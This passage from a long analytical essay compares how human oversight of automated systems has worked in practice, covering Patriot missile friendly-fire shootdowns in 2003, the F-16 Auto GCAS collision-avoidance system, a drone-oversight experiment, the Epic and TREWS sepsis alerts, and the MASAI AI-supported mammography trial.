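9 ÷ (9 + 410) ≈ 0.02

So about 98% of the silent objects would be friendly, and the software and crew would have to rule out nearly all of them on other grounds. They mostly did, as US units fired at 11 supposed missiles, of which nine were real. These figures leave out any false alerts that crews rejected. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

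However, the average combines two kinds of alert that differed greatly in accuracy. Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were right. The other was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and it destroyed the Tornado. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at Patriot units, as this count suggests, every alert of that kind was false, however carefully the engineers had designed the software. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

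Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. This is true, but a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have been enough, because both crews believed they were shooting at missiles.

### Why the veto failed

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley's 2007 report, operators' training did not cover this. Crews could overrule the software, but the Army's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and training consisted largely of rote drills.

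They had also lost some of the skill they needed to notice an error. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at keeping track of all the aircraft around them. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

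Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. US policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but he found that people often took this to mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

### What the Army and the RAF changed

The quickest and crudest change after the F/A-18 was shot down was to stop Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the US Air Force, which controlled their operations. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get that permission, so the rule protected friendly aircraft by giving up much of the missile defence. No more missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

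The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations that included surprises. The Army updated the software and tested a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. Staff there would decide whether to fire, instead of two people in a van, and would have a fuller picture of the airspace. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong.

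The British recommendations dealt with the silent aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit to warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. These measures are helpful because they take none of the Patriot crew's time. If they cut the share of silent friendly flights in the example above from 1% to 0.1%, the number of such flights would fall from 410 to 41.

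The human problems were harder to solve. When the Army tested the new software and coordination centre in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. The test crews had not been well prepared, so it is hard to say how much the new design contributed to the errors. In 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when operators met situations outside their training. Training courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley gives no error rates and had argued for most of these reforms since 1992, but he had unusually good access to the crews and tests.

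Hawley accepts that operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles attack at once. He objects to using automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, where the risk of misidentification is greater. Limiting automatic mode to ballistic missiles would be a sensible compromise, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the software had reported a ballistic missile.

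### How automatic ground-collision avoidance works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. Lyons, Ho and colleagues describe loss of the sense of direction and loss of consciousness in a hard turn as common causes. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military news page.

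Earlier systems on fighters mostly warned pilots and relied on them to react. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argue that warnings alone would not cut accidents much further. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

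1. The software finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and places it on a digital map of the terrain, as Airforce Technology explains.
2. It predicts the flight path from the aircraft's speed and direction and from what the pilot is doing with the controls, and continually compares the path with the terrain.
3. If the path leads into the ground, the software waits for as long as it can still recover the aircraft safely.
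4. If the pilot has not acted by then, it abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, which makes everyone on board feel five times their normal weight.
5. At a safe altitude, it returns control to the pilot, according to Asia Times.

A simplified calculation shows how long the software can wait. Suppose a jet is 1,000 metres above flat ground, diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. It is losing 100 metres of height a second and will crash in ten seconds. Rolling upright and starting to pull takes 1.5 seconds, or 150 metres. About 4 of the 5 g then bend the flight path upwards (the rest offsets gravity), an acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared. The jet follows a curve with a radius of

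200² ÷ 40 = 1,000 metres

and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres before it levels out. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the recovery needs 334 metres in all. The software can therefore leave the pilot alone for the first 6.7 of the ten seconds.

### Why waiting keeps the pilot in control

Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. In the example, a pilot who plans to pull up at 500 metres would never notice the system. If cautious engineers had set it to act at 600 metres, it would interrupt that pilot on every dive. Having the system wait also gives the pilot the most time to respond first, and the software more time to check whether the danger is real.

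The designers ranked their requirements in an order that may look odd for a safety system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the top requirement, the software may manoeuvre the aircraft only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. If its position data is unreliable, for example, it should do nothing, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that prevented a few more by constantly interrupting the pilot would interfere with the mission, and pilots would probably want to turn it off.

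Keeping false activations low took a lot of testing. In one series of flights, a US Air Force and NASA team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, some of them among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By comparison, US Patriot units had about 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war. The developers could test the system repeatedly over real terrain, which air-defence crews can't do with real attacks.

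Software that can choose between several escape routes can also wait longer before acting. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* tested this idea for larger aircraft. The software predicted three or five possible paths, waited until all of them led to a collision, and then flew the one with the most time left. If a pilot approaching a mountain can still turn away from it, such a system doesn't force a climb.

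### The override

Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the developers at first let them override the recovery at any time. In tests, however, even a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum safe height, according to Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA and is quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. A pilot whose disorientation has put the aircraft in danger is likely to push the wrong way.

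Descriptions of the finished system appear to conflict. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that it locks the controls during a recovery, while Airforce Technology reports that the pilot can stop it at any time. Both could be true if the software ignores ordinary stick movements but obeys a deliberate command to cancel. This design would sensibly preserve the pilot's authority without letting a confused reflex undo the recovery.

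Pilots resisted the system before it entered service on the F-16 in September 2014. Skoog says in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that their opinion completely reversed within weeks. He also told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most of the pilots it saved did not realise it had been flying the aircraft.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave that figure when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). Lockheed Martin helped develop it, but the figure is consistent with an earlier Air Force count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). These figures don't measure how often the system has pulled up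 unnecessarily. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### What makes one safer to automate

People authorize both systems in advance to act, and can override them if that turns out to be wrong. This arrangement works much better for avoiding the ground than for shooting down missiles.

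| | Patriot in 2003 | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must work out | Whether an unknown object is hostile | Whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground |
| Last safe moment to act | Depends partly on what the object is and does | Depends on the aircraft's own speed and performance |
| Result of acting wrongly | People in another aircraft may die | Usually a few seconds of unwanted climbing |
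| Chance to undo it | Only while the missile is in flight | The pilot cancels the manoeuvre or flies on afterwards |
| Who can use the override | The crew that fires | The person in danger |

The most important difference is probably that Auto GCAS deals with a narrow, measurable danger, so it can calculate how long it can safely wait before acting. A Patriot crew that waits for better evidence may lose the time it needs to intercept a real missile, and it can't be sure how much time it has. Even so, the Tornado shootdown suggests that the Army's training had the wrong priorities. "Engage early" is reasonable advice during a heavy attack, but it was dangerous in a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

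An action is also easier to authorise in advance if people will still want it when the moment comes. Hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, whatever the mission, but whether soldiers should shoot at something that resembles an anti-radiation missile depends on what the enemy has and who else is flying that day. Authority that depends on such conditions needs regular review, and Patriot's should therefore have been reviewed once it was clear that there were few Iraqi threats.

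An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS is less harmful than a mistaken Patriot launch, but the sudden 5-g pull could injure someone who isn't braced for it, spoil an attack or take the jet into the path of another. The developers have built a companion system that prevents collisions in the air, and a third that combines the two. The same software would be riskier on an airliner, where passengers may be out of their seats.

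The people whom a Patriot mistake could kill had no way to override the system. The Tornado's crew had followed the published procedures and didn't know that their IFF had failed. If they had known, they could have used a procedure for returning without it.

### Would removing people make fast systems better?

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that an override can work once a battle moves at machine speed. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* compares military decision-makers to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. When she can't keep up, she hides chocolates in her clothes, and her supervisor, seeing none unwrapped, orders the belt to speed up.

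Hill and Gerras challenge an assumption behind much military policy, that people and machines must do better together than either would alone because they are good at different things. They predict that sensors and autonomous weapons will produce decisions faster than people can make them, and that people will then improvise in ways that damage the system. People might approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI without checking, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it shows less information or handles more decisions alone. In each case a human would appear to be in the loop but have little control. Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli intelligence officer who used the Lavender targeting system, spent 20 seconds on each target and said he added nothing but "a stamp of approval".

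The authors think weapons that decide to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI built only to advise.

Patriot supports part of this argument. Its crews deferred to the software, and the standby rule was an improvised check that failed. But removing the people would not have helped. With the launchers ready and the system in automatic mode, Patriot would presumably still have fired at the false track in April, and sooner. The software made the original mistake in the Tornado shootdown, which the crew would probably have avoided by waiting. The crews were also not in Lucy's position, since US units fired 11 times in a month and Vane's complaint was mostly about boredom.

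The essay's case is stronger for an attack by dozens of missiles, where Hawley also sees a need for high automation. Auto GCAS shows that a machine can do better than a person when there are only seconds to act, but it did so under favourable conditions. Hill and Gerras extend their conclusion to lethal decisions in general, where objects are harder to identify and mistakes can't be reversed. Their evidence that people will improvise is mostly analogy and a few reported cases. They don't compare the errors people make under pressure with those the same system makes when acting alone.

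### Limiting a person to the safe options

Software could also leave the choice to a person but remove the options it classifies as dangerous. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the person's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

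A simulated AI greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the AI always left the right action available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. The researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

| Compared with six options | Two or four options | One option |
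|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | No significant difference | Lower |
| Correct decisions | No significant difference | More |
| Decision time | No significant difference | Shorter |

People with one option also felt they had less influence on the crash and understood the situation less well, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

Faas and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because designers could remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing options improved decisions only when no such choice was left, even though going from six options to two should have helped anyone who was guessing. One possible explanation is that the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people may already have been avoiding those.

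When the AI offered a single option, people could still refuse it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. This was mostly sensible, since the AI was right in nine videos out of ten. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would notice if the AI had removed the right action and left a wrong one. The participants were not professional drone operators, no real drone could crash, and the researchers measured how responsible participants felt, which may differ from how responsible they actually were.

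People with only one option may have been right to feel less responsible, since they could not have prevented the crash in the last video by choosing better. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers in this position can become scapegoats. Patriot's tactical director had more choice and could have aborted the missile, but had only moments to realise that it had been launched, that its target did not exist and that a friendly aircraft was nearby. An army that intends to hold somebody responsible for such a decision should at least make sure that the screen shows what each command will do.

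## Hospital sepsis alerts and AI-supported breast screening

Patriot crews had too little time for a single decision, whereas hospital staff more often have time to study any one patient closely, but not all of them. Hospital decision aids therefore pick out the patients whom experts should see first or look at twice. Researchers have measured both sepsis alerts and AI-supported breast screening by patients' outcomes, while the Air Force's trials measured the speed and validity of plans.

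Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Software can monitor every patient's records and alert staff to likely cases, but only staff can treat them.

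### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

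The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was

843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 0.12

so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even this overstates the help they got, because doctors had already started treating most of those patients. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in good time. That makes about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have speeded up.

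One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis, so part of what it detected was a doctor's existing suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data. The figure fell to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors, but the causes are hard to separate, because ignoring alerts is fairly sensible if they are usually wrong and, when right, usually late.

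Epic had published better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which do not reliably show when the illness began. A hospital choosing an aid therefore needs to know how the seller defined a case and how it decided when the case began.

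These results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025. The second version, released in 2022, fixes some of the first one's flaws, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, with the alert threshold set at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

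It still produces many alerts, because it recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. How bad this is depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | High scores for each correct one |
|---|---|
| Will this patient develop sepsis in the next 4 hours? | 24–69 |
| In the next 12 hours? | 21–35 |
| At any time during the stay? | 4–8 |

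The same scores are far more useful to a nurse drawing up a list of patients to watch, who is asking the last question, than to a doctor interrupted in the middle of another task, who is mostly asking the first. Hospitals can also silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first alert. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were right remained low.

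The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have had fewer alerts and missed more of its sepsis cases. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this affected 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The researchers left those cases out, so the model's reported results there are better than a doctor would see in practice. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

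### TREWS and the alert that asks for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis aid, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). At one community hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians who used TREWS.

TREWS estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medical history. When it flags a patient, the clinician can open a page in the electronic record that shows the analysis behind the alert, and enter whether the patient has sepsis. This gives the hospital a record of each judgement, including dismissals, which it wouldn't get from a pop-up that people just close.

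Over two years from April 2018, TREWS screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals. The table compares it with the first Epic model at Michigan.

| | Epic, version 1 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 7% | 2.1% |
| Patients flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 82% |
| Flags that were right | 12% | 25% |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 5% |

TREWS flags were right twice as often as the Epic model's, even though sepsis was much rarer among the TREWS patients, which should have made the flags less accurate. The comparison is rough because the researchers defined sepsis differently and studied different kinds of patient. The TREWS figures also come from the university that developed the system, while outsiders tested the Epic model.

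Clinicians responded to 89% of the TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The response rate was much higher than the 13% for Epic, although acknowledging an alert is not quite the same as evaluating a patient.

Clinicians' judgement helped considerably in separating correct alerts from false ones. A later check of the records found that 27% of the alerts they evaluated were right, compared with 51% of those they confirmed. They confirmed 71% of the alerts about patients with sepsis, dismissing the other 29%, and by subtraction confirmed about 25% of the alerts about everyone else. Some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions, because the later check relied on records and could misclassify patients.

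The same data show alert fatigue, with clinicians less likely to respond within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. When patients did have sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts that arrived between 3 pm and 7 am, and alerts about patients who lacked the key symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. A second opinion could be most useful for these last two groups, since doctors need little help to recognise a textbook case. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were more likely to respond, so exposure to the system may increase responses as well as reduce them.

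### Deaths among patients with prompt confirmation

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers the study, reports this as a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a fall from roughly 18% to 14%.

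However, nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an overwhelmed care team, for example, might leave an alert waiting and also give worse care. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. Half of 2,000 sepsis patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time. The other half are on overstretched wards, where 20% die and staff confirm 40% of alerts in time. The example assumes that confirming an alert does not affect survival.

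| | Confirmed in time | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 96 deaths among 800 patients | 24 among 200 |
| Overstretched wards | 80 among 400 | 120 among 600 |
| All patients | 176 among 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 among 800 (18%) |

The difference is 3.3 points, the same as in the real study, even though the alerts had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such factors as they could, so their result is probably less biased than this. But a team's workload at the moment of an alert and a doctor's impression that a patient looks ill are both hard to measure.

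Earlier treatment may explain only part of the 18.7% reduction in deaths. In the adoption data, patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier than patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or left unanswered. If each hour saved reduces deaths by 4%, that would reduce deaths by about 7%. The rest could come from closer monitoring and other treatment, or from differences between the patients. This calculation is rough because the 4% is an estimate from observational data, but it is a reason to be cautious about the full 18.7%.

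The study also could not show how many patients would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. All these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The SCREEN trial addressed that question by hiding the alerts on some wards. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. The software ran on 45 wards in five hospitals throughout the trial, but at first it recorded alerts without showing them. Every two months the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order, until all 45 had them. This let them compare patients whose alerts were visible with those whose alerts were hidden, without relying on who chose to respond.

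Every ward moved from hidden to visible alerts, so anything else that changed over the same months could distort the comparison. The pandemic may have done so, since some wards took Covid-19 patients during the trial, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. Randomising the order in which wards switched and adjusting the analysis for time reduce this problem.

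Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that patients on wards with visible alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. This is stronger evidence that alerts can save lives than the TREWS result. The alert used a simple bedside score and no machine learning, so part of the benefit of these systems may come from prompting someone to look at the patient. The trial compared alerts with no electronic screening, so a hospital that already has a basic alert shouldn't expect the same gain from replacing it with a more sophisticated one.

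Trials of machine-learning alerts are still scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, covers 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened to patients rather than just accuracy. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. But an alert can also lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them, and a hospital that measures only how quickly sepsis patients are treated will miss this.

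### How the MASAI trial sorted mammograms

Breast screening is less urgent than detecting sepsis, but cases are rarer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority of women screened have no cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. AI can save time by deciding which mammograms need a second reader.

The Swedish trial known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this on about 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

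1. The software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that score 1–9 go to one radiologist. Those that score 10 go to two.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests or refers the case to a meeting of two radiologists. Radiologists had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

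A person therefore read every image, and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Hiding the AI's marks at first is a form of cognitive forcing, since radiologists have to search the image before they see them. This adds little time because they have to read the image anyway.

The sorting worked because the scores separated the women so well by risk. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column below is an illustration that assumes a second reader would find 10% more cancers at every level of risk, close to the average benefit of double reading in earlier research.

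| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer | Second readings needed to find one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | about 51,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 140 |

A second reader checking 50 images an hour would need less than three hours to find one more cancer among the women who scored 10, and about 1,000 hours among those who scored 1–7. In the laboratory test by Rastogi and colleagues, giving people more time when the AI was unsure hardly improved their overall accuracy. In MASAI, another trained reader gave the extra attention to a small group that contained 85% of the cancers found.

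Whether a given share of false alarms is tolerable depends on how much work each one causes. In MASAI, only about 7% of the women who scored 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found. A sepsis alert with that record would be a nuisance, but a high score in MASAI didn't interrupt anyone. It added one more reading to a radiologist's existing list, and most of the women never had to know about it.

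### Where the 44% saving came from

Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The breakdown below is estimated from the numbers of women, high scores and meetings, counting two readings for each meeting.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 53,000 | 52,900 |
| Second readings | 4,200 | 52,900 |
| Readings at meetings | 4,000 | 3,900 |

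Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer second readings, so radiologists didn't have to read any image faster. Saving the same time by speeding up both readers would have meant cutting the time for each reading by nearly half. The researchers had worried that radiologists working alone would refer more cases, but the number of meetings hardly changed.

The trial counted readings but did not time them. Lång and colleagues assume 50 readings an hour. At that rate, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 970 hours. The real saving may be smaller, because turning on the marks takes time and the images that still get two readers are presumably the harder ones.

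The Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would also have given each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. Radiologists can do more in that time because their main evidence is the image in front of them, most of those in the trial had read thousands of mammograms a year, and they could learn from follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. The people who reviewed the Minab school did not reliably have any of these advantages.

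### Cancers found at screening and between screenings

AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and the usual method found 262, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Some women developed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to have a worse prognosis, and a radiologist could have seen some of them earlier.

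Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

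The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as an established benefit, which the result does not support.

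The improvement in sensitivity was significant, but it needs careful reading. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the two sensitivities are

338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have made a woman ill. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

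The types of cancer found support the first explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Detection of low-grade, non-invasive cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), though these differences are only descriptive. It will take more years to establish whether women live longer.

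A hospital that is short of radiologists can justify the system without settling this, because radiologists using it did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The uncertainty matters more for a hospital that has enough staff and would buy the AI to save lives.

All the images came from one Swedish region and one make of machine, and one group of mostly experienced radiologists read them. Results from routine use elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening, and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These were not randomised trials, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

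### Whether radiologists trust a low score too much

A radiologist who knows that an image scored 2 may look at it less carefully. In designing MASAI, Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and wanted to use this effect. They reasoned that knowing a woman's risk would make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms when scores were low or dismiss findings when scores were high. Showing the score first therefore affects how suspicious radiologists are, while hiding the marks lets them search the image for themselves. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show whether radiologists would do better without seeing the scores.

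Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the top 1% of risk scores, although their instructions were to recall nearly all of them. This is good evidence that they did not over-rely on high scores, but weak evidence about low scores, where over-reliance would mean missing a cancer.

The best reassurance that low scores did not make radiologists careless is that interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result, did not increase. They would have increased if carelessness had outweighed the AI's benefits. However, a drop in missed cancers among women with high scores could hide a smaller rise among the rest. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1–7, but this count can't show whether such a rise occurred, because they had seen the scores. If a low score made them miss other cancers, the count would be too low and a second reading would look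 less useful than it is.

Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference worth watching. This type can be hard to see on a mammogram, and it was the only main type with fewer cases in the AI group. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier research that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers.

Low scores also do less to rule out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, than cancers that radiologists can see on the current mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI and a newer one to past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers,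 the figure stayed at about 45%. Under either version, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would therefore have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist. A second reader could have helped some of these women, but not most, since only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

Laboratory evidence gives more reason to worry. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, so experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. However, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment with no real patients,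 and classifying an image is harder to get exactly right than deciding whether to recall someone.

Lång and colleagues warn that overreliance could grow if results like theirs persuade radiologists that the AI is safe. So far, any added trust seems to have helped. Detection in the AI group was 20% higher than in the other group after the first 80,000 women and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because radiologists were learning to work with the system and perhaps trusting it more.

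A hospital could monitor the problem by planting old images of known cancers with a low score attached. For the same effort, this would reveal much more than sending a random sample of low-scoring images to a second reader. Cancers are so rare in the low-scoring group that a 5% sample of its 30,464 women would contain less than one detectable cancer at the rate the trial found. The hospital would have to make sure that none of the planted images could enter a real patient's record.

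### Whether skills fade

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The best-known evidence of fading skill also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth about 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed, but a fall of that size within months is worrying.

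MASAI could not have detected a similar loss among radiologists. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so they still read without it in about half their sessions. Nearly all had also learned the job before the AI arrived. Radiologists at a clinic that used AI for every woman would no longer get practice reading without it, and the newest might never acquire the skill.

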